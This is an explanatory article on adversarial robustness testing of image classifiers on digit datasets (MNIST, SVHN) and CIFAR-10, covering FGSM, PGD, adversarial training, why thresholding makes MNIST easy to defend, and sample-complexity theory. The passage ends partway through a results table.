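# Adversarial robustness tests on digit and house-number images, and the comparison of defences across datasets

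## What a robustness test measures, and why digit datasets are used for it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to mislead it. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes and are now nearly always neural networks. Much of this work uses very small pictures of digits. The two main collections are MNIST, which contains greyscale handwritten digits, and SVHN (Street View House Numbers), which contains colour photographs of building numbers. A defence that works on these pictures may fail on photographs of animals or vehicles, and a score of 90% on one collection can be a weaker result than 50% on another. Judging a score therefore requires knowing what it measures and what the attacker was allowed to do.

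### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it, without changing its true label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and used MNIST from the start. They treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, find the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. They found adversarial examples for every network and every image they tried, with changes that a person can hardly see. For one small MNIST network with a test error of 1.64%, an average (root-mean-square) distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero.

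Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. In the same paper, the classifier still got about half the digits right under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made them barely readable to a person. A robustness test therefore has to search for harmful changes, because random sampling would miss them.

The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, still describes a natural-looking input that is very close to a real one and makes the network give the wrong output. The test itself has changed. Most papers now fix in advance the largest change an attacker may make and measure how often the attacker succeeds within that limit, rather than finding the smallest change that works. The perturbation limit, written ε, is measured by a stated norm on pixel values that run from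 0 to 1.

A norm reduces the whole change, which is one number per pixel, to a single size. Four are common in this field. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that changed. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives a change of 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2, 78.4 in L1 and 784 in L0. Turning three black pixels white gives a change of 1 in L∞, about 1.7 in L2, and 3 in both L1 and L0. The second change is ten times larger than the first in L∞ but 26 times smaller in L1, so a limit on the size of a change is meaningful only if the norm is stated.

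The L∞ norm is the most common choice. Its limits are often written as fractions such as 8/255 (about 0.031) because ordinary image files store each colour value in steps of 1/255. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, allows 8/255 on colour images but 0.3 on MNIST, nearly ten times as much, on the grounds that MNIST is the easier task.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why a change of a few hundredths per pixel can matter. If a unit computes a weighted sum w·x of the pixels, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε raises the sum most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The sum then grows by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect on the sum therefore grows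 with n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random changes raise the sum at some pixels and lower it at others, so they mostly cancel, which fits the noise result above.

### Attacks, and the two accuracies

Goodfellow and his co-authors turned this argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on image x with true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in pixel space in which the loss rises fastest. FGSM keeps only the sign at each pixel and takes one full step:

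x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For a linear model, no attack within the same L∞ limit can increase the loss more than FGSM does. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the strongest attack, because the gradient changes with the input and the direction that most increases the loss at x may not do so a short distance away.

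Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bend by taking many small steps and computing a fresh gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region after each step. For an L∞ limit, the projection moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed interval, and it sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the region, and a tester may restart it several times.

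PGD owes its reputation to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of objects). The runs ended far apart but at nearly equal losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They note that the experiment does not rule out a few isolated points with a much higher loss.

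A tester can report a model's accuracy with and without an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Images that the model misclassified before the attack also count as failures, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy is an upper estimate of a model's robustness, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Zhang and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 with several attacks at the same perturbation limit. It classified 50.9% of the test images correctly under ten steps of PGD, 49.5% under twenty and 46.3% under AutoAttack. This modest decline suggests that PGD's estimate was fairly close. Another of their networks, trained on random noise with extra weight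 on the worst samples, scored 41.8% under ten PGD steps but 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, an older gradient attack that maximises a different function. With PGD alone, this network would have seemed moderately robust. A frequent cause of such gaps is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that runs without tuning and serves as a standard test. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The other targets particular wrong classes, using a loss that stays the same when a network multiplies all its outputs by a constant, because such scaling can otherwise flatten the gradient. The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for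 the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps each change that brings the model closer to a wrong answer. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Because AutoAttack is fixed, it can miss the weakness of an unusual defence. For such cases, testers design an adaptive attack for the particular defence. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the limit changes the correct prediction. True robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy measured under attack, and the gap can be wide on large networks.

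### Adversarial training

The most common defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the worst loss within the limit small, on average over images and labels drawn from the data:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the defender the outer minimization. In practice, each training step takes a batch of images, holds the network fixed while PGD approximates the inner maximum, and then updates the parameters on the altered images as if they were ordinary data. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the largest loss within the limit is small, no permitted change fools the network. PGD finds a large loss but not necessarily the largest, so a trained network doesn't inherit this guarantee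 and still needs testing.

In a 2014 paper, Goodfellow and his co-authors used an earlier form of adversarial training that needs less computation, with an equal mix of clean and FGSM images. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. That is a robust accuracy of about 82%, but against a one-step attack, which is a weak test.

### The datasets

The table lists the five most relevant datasets. The sizes of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rows for Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet describe the standard versions.

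| Dataset | Content | Image size (pixels) | Colour | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing | 28 × 28 | grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | house-number digits | 32 × 32 | colour | 10 | 73,257 | 26,032 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
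| ImageNet | objects of many kinds | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | colour | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 (validation set) |

American census staff and high-school students wrote MNIST's digits, and each digit is centred on an empty background. Fashion-MNIST uses the same format, so researchers can swap one dataset for the other without changing code.

Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) built SVHN from house numbers in Google Street View photographs. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, they regarded the reading of handwritten digits as virtually solved, whereas the best programs of the time were much worse than people at reading characters in photographs. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers*, automated algorithms and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk together found and transcribed the digits. The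 33,402 training photographs yielded 73,257 digits, a little over two per photograph.

Robustness researchers mostly use the version with one digit per image. The dataset's creators widened the box around each digit to a square, then resized it to 32 × 32 pixels. This keeps the digit's proportions but leaves pieces of neighbouring digits at the sides. A picture labelled 3 may show half of a 5 next to it, and the classifier has to learn to identify only the digit in the middle. Lighting, typeface, blur and background also vary. Stanford's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* also includes 531,131 additional digits, which it describes as somewhat less difficult. Training on these as well gives a team about eight times as much data, so two SVHN scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the defences.

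### Why researchers choose small images

The reason people give most often for using digit datasets is computing time. Ten steps of PGD on a batch take ten forward and backward passes through the network, and the parameter update takes an eleventh. Adversarial training should therefore take about eleven times as long as ordinary training, and measured times are close to this. Zhang and colleagues report that an epoch (one pass through the training set) on CIFAR-10 takes 3 seconds for ordinary training of a ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers, and 30 seconds for ten-step PGD training. Over their 100 epochs, that is five minutes compared with fifty. For a large vision transformer, a much bigger type of network, an epoch on the same small images went from 82 seconds to 950.

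A single run takes only fifty minutes, so training time for one run does not explain why anyone still uses MNIST. Time matters more with larger images and with many runs. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. Even if a large image took no longer to process than a small one, the 30-second epoch would grow to almost 13 minutes, and 100 epochs would take 21 hours. The *PRBench* comparison covers 229 trained models, which would take one machine about 200 days to train at that rate.

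Many experiments require training a network repeatedly, both because training is partly random and because researchers often compare a range of settings. To learn how robustness depends on the strength of a penalty, for example, a researcher must train several networks at each strength to see how much the results vary. Digit datasets keep the computation for this small, which also made it practical for Mądry and colleagues to use 100,000 restarts per image in their experiment.

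Small problems also permit exact analysis. For the classifier of 3s and 7s, write the label y as +1 or −1 and the score as w·x + b, where b is a constant. The worst change within an L∞ limit lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, that is, ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The inner maximum in the training formula then has a closed form:

log(1 + exp( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b) ))

No search is necessary, and one can see directly that the attacker exploits large weights. No analysis this simple exists for a deep network on photographs. Proving that a whole network is robust also gets harder as images and networks grow.

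The last reason is that new methods can be compared with more than a decade of earlier results, since the founding papers of 2013, 2014 and 2017 all report results on MNIST. These comparisons are useful only when the tests use the same norm, perturbation limit and attack, and often they do not.

### Digit datasets in 2025 and 2026

Digit datasets remain in regular use, though seldom as the only evidence. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, count MNIST and SVHN among the most commonly used datasets in work on robustness and compression. They suspected that networks which compress well are easier to attack, because compression favours weight matrices with a few dominant directions, which an attacker can exploit. To isolate this mechanism, they trained a network with a single hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They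 added a penalty that concentrates the weight matrix in a few directions, and held the matrix's overall size fixed so that only its structure varied. As the penalty grew, the network withstood pruning better, but its robust accuracy fell steeply. They then inspected the matrix and confirmed that the adversarial changes lined up with its dominant directions. Later experiments used CIFAR-10, transformers and ImageNet, with SVHN as one of several replications. The MNIST experiment made the mechanism visible, but the claim that it matters elsewhere rests on the larger datasets.

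Digit datasets are also used in broad comparisons of training methods. *PRBench* includes MNIST and SVHN among its seven datasets, and uses a simple four-layer network for MNIST and much larger ones for SVHN.

Digit datasets are also used to test new network designs, such as Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which replace the fixed activation functions of an ordinary network with curves that the network learns. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares three KAN designs for images on SVHN and CIFAR-10, under FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack and with several defences. The earlier studies it reviews relied heavily on MNIST, and their results disagree. Ostanin and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary multilayer network was more robust than a KAN on MNIST. Djosic and colleagues (2024), who tested different KAN variants on MNIST, found that the ranking depended on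 the attack. The ordinary network was the most robust of five networks under FGSM but among the weakest under PGD, where two KAN variants came out ahead.

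## Why MNIST is easy to defend: nearly black-and-white pixels

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST that classified 89.3% of the test images correctly when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3. With the same method, their best CIFAR-10 network, though far bigger, reached 45.8% at a limit of 8/255, about a tenth of the MNIST limit. Much of the gap arises because nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white, so a network can undo a moderate change to one by rounding it back.

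### A network that withstands changes of 0.3

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. The first layer has 32 filters and the second has 64. A max-pooling step follows each convolutional layer and keeps the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. A fully connected layer of 1,024 units comes after the second pooling step. With ordinary training, the network reached a clean accuracy of 99.2%, which FGSM at ε = 0.3 cut to 6.4%.

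For the robust version, Mądry and colleagues trained the same network on PGD examples, using 40 steps of size 0.01 from a random starting point. They preferred PGD to FGSM because, when the perturbation limit was large, networks trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. The PGD-trained network's clean accuracy was 98.8%, only 0.4 percentage points below that of the non-robust version. Its accuracy under attack fell as the attacker searched harder, from 95.6% under FGSM to 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

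Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-10, from 95.2% to 87.3%. The group used a residual network, a standard deep design, with its layers widened tenfold. After adversarial training, the network scored 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

The perturbation limit used on MNIST is large, but it must stay below 0.5 for the test to be meaningful. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then gives the same answer for every digit and is right only about a tenth of the time. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 in 2015 after testing only with FGSM. FGSM moves every pixel by the full 0.7, so on a black-and-white image it overshoots the grey that would have defeated the classifier.

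### Four years of attacks on one network

In June 2017 Mądry's group invited other researchers to break a second network of the same design. An entry consisted of the 10,000 MNIST test images with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Ecosyste.ms' *MNIST Adversarial Examples Challenge* has a copy of the rules and the two leaderboards. At first the organisers published the code and architecture but kept the weights secret, so attackers had to craft their images on other networks and hope they would also fool the hidden one. This is called a black-box attack. The most successful entry, which left the network's accuracy at 92.76%, came from AdvGAN, a method that trains one neural network to produce adversarial examples for another.

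The organisers released the model's weights in October 2017 and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model. Their initial entry, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, reduced the model's accuracy to 89.62%. By August 2021, almost four years later, the best attack had reduced it to 88.00%, fooling the model on only 162 more images out of 10,000. The organisers stopped taking entries in May 2022, according to the project's page, *mnist challenge* (2017).

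Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is listed on the white-box leaderboard as reducing the network's accuracy to 88.25%. If gradient masking had inflated the original score by much, this attack would probably have revealed it. The 88% is still an upper estimate of this network's accuracy at this limit, but it has been well tested.

### What the network learned

The network is small enough for a person to inspect most of its weights, and Mądry and colleagues did so. In the first layer of the robust network, only 3 of the 32 filters did anything, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter cannot detect an edge or a stroke. It multiplies the whole image by a constant. The layer then adds a bias and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a pixel x, each working filter therefore computes

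ReLU(αx − β)

with constants α and β. The output is zero for every pixel below β/α, so the filter acts as a threshold.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.3, the filter outputs 0 for a black pixel, which has the value 0. The output is still 0 if an attacker raises the pixel to 0.3, so the change doesn't reach later layers. With α = 1, the same holds for every pixel darker than β − ε.

White pixels need a little more work. With the same filter, a white pixel gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a white pixel that the attacker has darkened to 0.7 gives 0.4, so the change gets through. Now add a filter with β = 0.7 and subtract its output:

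ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7)

An untouched white pixel gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the darkened one gives 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. The untouched black pixel and the brightened one both give 0. Two copies of the image with different cut-offs are therefore enough for a later layer to recover every pixel that was originally pure black or pure white. The trained network made three copies, each with a different cut-off. Mądry and colleagues found that the second layer's weights were also sparse and that only the filters using those three copies mattered, but they did not show that the layer performs exactly this subtraction.

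They also found that the constants the robust network's output layer adds to each digit's score were far from equal. A second robust network, trained from a different random start, had a very similar pattern. They guessed that some digits are especially easy to attack, and that the network learned to predict those digits less readily.

The network had learned these features through adversarial training. When the group built the same features into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. This suggests that thresholds aren't the whole explanation, but other researchers had much more success with a different kind of threshold.

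### Rounding every pixel to black or white

The simplest kind of thresholding sets each pixel to 0 if it is below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white pixel can fall only to 0.7, so thresholding restores both to their original values. In general, an attacker with limit ε can push a pixel across the cut-off only if its original value lies within ε of 0.5. For ε = 0.3, this means pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, which on MNIST are mostly along the edges of the strokes.

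Thresholding is close to the best possible defence for a purely black-and-white image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it withstands any change of less than 0.5 per pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can erase the image by turning every pixel the same grey.

Unlike MNIST digits, colour photographs have pixel values throughout the range from 0 to 1. A change of only 8/255 (about 0.031) pushes a value of 0.48 over the cut-off, and rounding then turns that into a change of 1 in the network's input. If a photograph's values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 6% of them would lie within 8/255 of the cut-off. An attacker could then flip about 190 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (three per pixel).

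Rounding also discards most of the shading and colour, which a classifier needs to tell a cat from a dog. Using more cut-offs would keep more detail, but more pixel values would then lie close to a cut-off. With ten evenly spaced cut-offs, an attacker could push about 63% of the values across one.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, measured how much of the MNIST network's robustness this step could reproduce. They trained an ordinary convolutional network without adversarial training, rounding its input at 0.5 during both training and testing. They compared it with the same kind of network without rounding and with the trained network that Mądry's group had released. The median distance in the table is the L∞ change at which half of the test images are misclassified.

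| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at L∞ 0.3 | Median L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Ordinary network with rounded input | 98.5% | 64% | 0.34 |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8% | 88% | 0.34 |

Rounding alone raised robust accuracy from 0% to 64%, almost three quarters of what adversarial training achieved. Schott and colleagues concluded that adversarial training did not do much better than rounding. The medians support this conclusion, but at the limit of 0.3 the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy is still 24 points higher.

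When the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.34, the adversarially trained network's accuracy drops from 88% to 50%, while the rounding network's drops only from 64% to 50%. Mądry and colleagues trained their network at a limit of 0.3, and their own plots also show a sharp drop just past it. Part of their network's lead comes from testing it at that same limit.

The 64% figure needs care because rounding is a textbook case of gradient masking. A small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded image, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and plain PGD has no direction to follow. Schott and colleagues therefore used attacks that do not depend on the true gradient. Some computed gradients as if rounding left its input unchanged, some estimated gradients numerically, and some transferred adversarial examples from another network. Each attack on its own left between 67% and 85% of the images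 correctly classified, and 64% stayed correctly classified under every attack. A better search for which edge pixels to flip might lower this figure further.

It is less clear why adversarial training itself stops working at larger limits. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports retraining the MNIST network with limits from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1. Training did not succeed above 0.3, which the paper attributes to the changes being so large that a person can plainly see them. That explanation works for limits of 0.5 and more, where any image can be turned uniformly grey, but it is weak for 0.4. At that limit a black pixel stays at or below 0.4 and a white one at or above 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.5 still separates them. Schott and colleagues also built a classifier that combines rounding with a separate model of what each digit looks like, and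 its median L∞ distance was 0.44. If their attacks were strong enough, robustness at 0.4 is possible on MNIST, and the training procedure caused the failure.

### Why robustness can require more data

Rounding explains how a network can resist changes of 0.3 on MNIST, but not why adversarial training did so much worse on CIFAR-10, where the permitted changes are tiny and people have no trouble with the altered pictures. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) begins with a CIFAR-10 network that classified almost all its training images correctly even under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. On MNIST, training and test scores were close together, and robust accuracy on the test images was around 90%. The CIFAR-10 network's robustness evidently did not carry over to new images, which suggested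 that 50,000 images might be enough to learn the classes but too few to learn them robustly.

To find out whether such a gap can exist in principle, the group, which included Mądry, analysed two artificial kinds of data for which they could calculate the number of examples needed. In the Gaussian model there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and d features that stand for pixels. An unknown vector θ of length √d marks the centre of one class, and −θ marks the centre of the other. A typical coordinate of θ therefore has a size of about 1. Each example is

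x = yθ + σg,

where g consists of independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise level σ be as large as a small constant times d^¼. When d is large, the noise in any single feature is then much bigger than the signal.

One labelled example is enough to classify new ones with at most 1% error, with high probability. The example (x, y) gives a linear classifier with weights w = yx, which assigns a new example x′ to a class by the sign of w·x′. The weights are a noisy copy of θ. In the sum w·x′, the signal contributes θ·θ = d in the right direction. The noise terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their total is of order σ²√d. When σ is a small constant times d^¼, this total is a small fraction of d, so w·x′ usually has the right sign.

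This noise no longer cancels under attack. As with the classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, the worst L∞ change of size ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Each of the d weights contains noise of size about σ, so the attacker can remove about εσd from a margin of d. The classifier built from one example therefore fails once ε exceeds about 1/σ, which is of order d^−¼ and shrinks as the images get larger.

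More examples help because averaging n of them, each multiplied by its label, reduces the noise in each weight to about σ/√n. The attacker's gain from the noise falls to εσd/√n, which stays well below d if n is larger than a constant times ε²σ². Since σ² is of order √d, the classifier needs on the order of ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this number is enough for every ε up to 1/4. Going from the 784 pixels of a digit to the 150,528 values of an ImageNet crop would multiply √d by about 14, but one example would still be enough for ordinary accuracy.

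Perhaps averaging is just a poor method, and a cleverer one would need less data. Schmidt and colleagues rule this out almost completely with a lower bound that covers every possible learning algorithm, neural networks included. The proof treats θ itself as random, with each coordinate drawn from a standard Gaussian, and it goes roughly like this:

1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is their label-corrected average, shrunk towards zero. If n is much smaller than σ², the estimate is close to zero in every coordinate, with a typical size of about √n/σ.
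2. The attacker computes this estimate from the same examples, subtracts it from every image of class +1 and adds it to every image of class −1.
3. As far as anyone can tell from the n examples, the images of both classes now follow the same distribution, centred at zero. No classifier can do better than guess, and its robust error is about one half.
4. The attack is within the rules as long as no coordinate of the estimate is larger than ε. The largest of d Gaussian coordinates exceeds the typical one by a factor of order √(log d). The attack therefore works whenever n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d).

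With σ of order d^¼, robust learning is impossible with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. This differs from the sufficient number only by constants and a factor of log d, which is 6.7 for MNIST-sized images. The attack in the proof does not depend on the classifier. One shift per class works against any classifier trained on those examples, so even this simple model reproduces the transfer between networks that black-box attacks rely on.

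### Why black-and-white data escape the problem

Given the Gaussian result, it is puzzling that adversarial training works well on MNIST with only 60,000 images. Schmidt and colleagues therefore analysed data that resemble MNIST more closely. In their Bernoulli model, each feature is either +1 (white) or −1 (black). One class has an unknown pattern θ of +1s and −1s, and the other has the opposite pattern, −θ. Each feature of an example matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is a small number of order d^−¼.

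Here too, one labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy, because comparing a new image with it reveals the new image's class. Two examples of the same class agree on any given pixel with probability ½ + 2τ², and examples of opposite classes with probability ½ − 2τ². For d = 784, the 1% guarantee requires τ to be about 0.23. Two examples of the same class then agree on about 477 of the 784 pixels on average, whereas chance would give 392 with a standard deviation of 14.

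A linear classifier is as vulnerable to attack here as in the Gaussian model. The attacker removes ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, and even the ideal weights w = θ have an average margin of only 2τ‖w‖₁, because each pixel agrees with its pattern only a little more than half the time. If ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however many examples it has learned from. Below that limit, robustness is possible but takes many examples. Weights learned from a few examples have the wrong sign at many pixels, which reduces the margin while ‖w‖₁ stays the same. Schmidt and colleagues show that a linear classifier needs at least on the order of ε²d / log d examples. For an ε of the same order as τ, this is about √d / log d, much as in the Gaussian model.

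Thresholding removes the difficulty. A step before the classifier turns every feature into +1 if it is at least 0 and into −1 otherwise. Black and white are 2 apart on this scale, so an attacker with any ε below 1 (0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1) cannot move a feature across zero, and thresholding recovers the original image exactly. Robust error then equals ordinary error, and one example is enough again.

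Rounding does not help in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound there applies to every classifier, including those that round. A Gaussian feature can take any value, so it can fall just beside the cut-off, and a small shift moves the entire distribution. In the Bernoulli model, no feature is near the cut-off. The two kinds of data are equally easy to classify without an adversary, but the number of examples needed for robustness differs by a factor of roughly √d. For this reason, Schmidt and colleagues conjectured that thresholding explained the success of many MNIST defences of the time.

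### Tests on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10

The group then checked whether real images behave the same way. They trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of each dataset, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. They trained with 20 steps of PGD on MNIST and 10 on the other two datasets, using several perturbation limits, and always tested with 20 steps. For each subset size and test limit, they reported the best network they found, because they wanted to learn about the data rather than a particular network.

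SVHN is especially useful for this experiment because, with its additional digits, it offers more than 600,000 training images, enough to show where accuracy levels off. Clean accuracy on SVHN stopped rising well before robust accuracy reached its maximum, so after a certain point extra images improved only the network's accuracy under attack. On all three datasets, the network needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy with an attacker than without one.

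On MNIST they also replaced the network's first convolutional layer with a thresholding layer. It has two fixed channels, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), which use the same cut-offs as the subtraction above. With this layer, the networks needed far fewer images to reach the same robust accuracy. A network with cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9 and no adversarial training came close to the best published robustness of 2018 at a limit of 0.1. The original network could have learned these filters from data, so the new layer added no abilities and only removed the need to learn the thresholds.

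This success seems to conflict with the failure of Mądry and colleagues' hand-built network, which PGD fooled on every image. The different limits probably explain part of the gap. An attacker can do much less with the grey pixels along the strokes at 0.1 than at 0.3, and an ordinary network is already slightly robust at small limits. The rounding network of Schott and colleagues did well even at 0.3, but full rounding removes every change that doesn't move a pixel across the cut-off. A ReLU filter lets changes above its cut-off through, so later layers have to cancel them, and ordinary training doesn't reward that cancellation.

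Thresholding filters in the network helped on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as expected for colour photographs whose pixels take the full range of values. This comparison is the best evidence that MNIST is easy to defend because its pixels are nearly black and white.

The robust accuracies in these experiments are probably somewhat too high. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost almost four points of accuracy when the attack was strengthened from 40 PGD steps to 100 steps with 20 restarts, and Schmidt and colleagues tested with only 20 steps. A stronger attack would lower the curves, but it is unlikely to change whether clean or robust accuracy levels off first on SVHN.

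### What the theory does not cover

The theorems cover two simple distributions, and neither describes photographs. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how training data affect robustness and makes the same criticism of the whole field. Most of the field's formal results rest on uniform, Gaussian or Bernoulli data, with assumptions that real datasets do not meet.

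Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why the Gaussian lower bound might not apply to real images. First, the noise in real images may be much smaller than the model assumes. Second, the bound concerns algorithms that must work for most possible values of θ, whereas the patterns in photographs are special, and a designer can build knowledge of them into a network. The thresholding layer is an example of this, though it is useful only on MNIST.

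The theorems also cover only the number of training examples needed, not the difficulty of training. Mądry and colleagues saw this difficulty on MNIST, where they began with a tiny network that had layers of 2 and 4 filters and 64 hidden units. It classified digits accurately after ordinary training, but after PGD training at ε = 0.3 it gave the same digit for every image. The network was too small to represent a robust boundary between classes, which is more complicated than an ordinary one. Lack of data was not the cause, since the network was trained on all 60,000 images.

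For CIFAR-10, the theory suggested looking for more training images. Xiong and colleagues list adding real or generated images among the techniques that improve robustness, and the best CIFAR-10 scores are now far above the 47% of 2018. This is consistent with the prediction but does not confirm the Gaussian model, because larger networks and better training also contributed.

All these results concern the L∞ norm, where thresholding works because the attacker can't move any pixel far. An L0 limit lets the attacker turn a few pixels from black to white. Rounding leaves those changes intact, and the MNIST network is much weaker under such limits than you would expect from its 88%.

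If MNIST is easy to defend because its pixels are nearly binary, then robustness on MNIST should change when the pixel values are altered but the digits stay just as legible. Researchers have tested this directly with altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

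## The same images with altered pixel values: how robustness changes while the task does not

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) gave MNIST digits more grey pixels and pushed the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs towards black and white. A person can still name the digit or object in nearly all these versions, so the labels still hold. The group trained new networks on each version and attacked them on the same version. With the perturbation limit fixed at 8/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43% to almost 80%.

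The researchers altered the images before the attack, whereas a thresholding defence rounds pixel values after it. Saturating photographs would therefore not protect a real classifier, because an attacker could change a photograph before it was saturated. The experiment measures how much robustness depends on the pixel values in a dataset.

### Smoothing digits and saturating photographs

Ding and colleagues smoothed digits by replacing each pixel with the average of a small square around it whenever that average was higher than the original value. The strokes stay white, but their edges fade into the black background. A larger square gives a wider grey border. The group also made a version of MNIST with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1.

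For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which replaces each pixel value x by

sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

where p is the saturation level. Take a value of 0.6 at level 16. Here 2x − 1 is 0.2 and the exponent is 1/8, so the power is about 0.82. Half of that is 0.41, and adding 0.5 gives 0.91. By symmetry, 0.4 becomes 0.09. Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, lower levels pull every value towards mid-grey, and an infinite level rounds to 0 or 1.

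The training and attack settings were the same as in Mądry and colleagues' work, with perturbation limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy in the table is the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD.

| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
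| MNIST, smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
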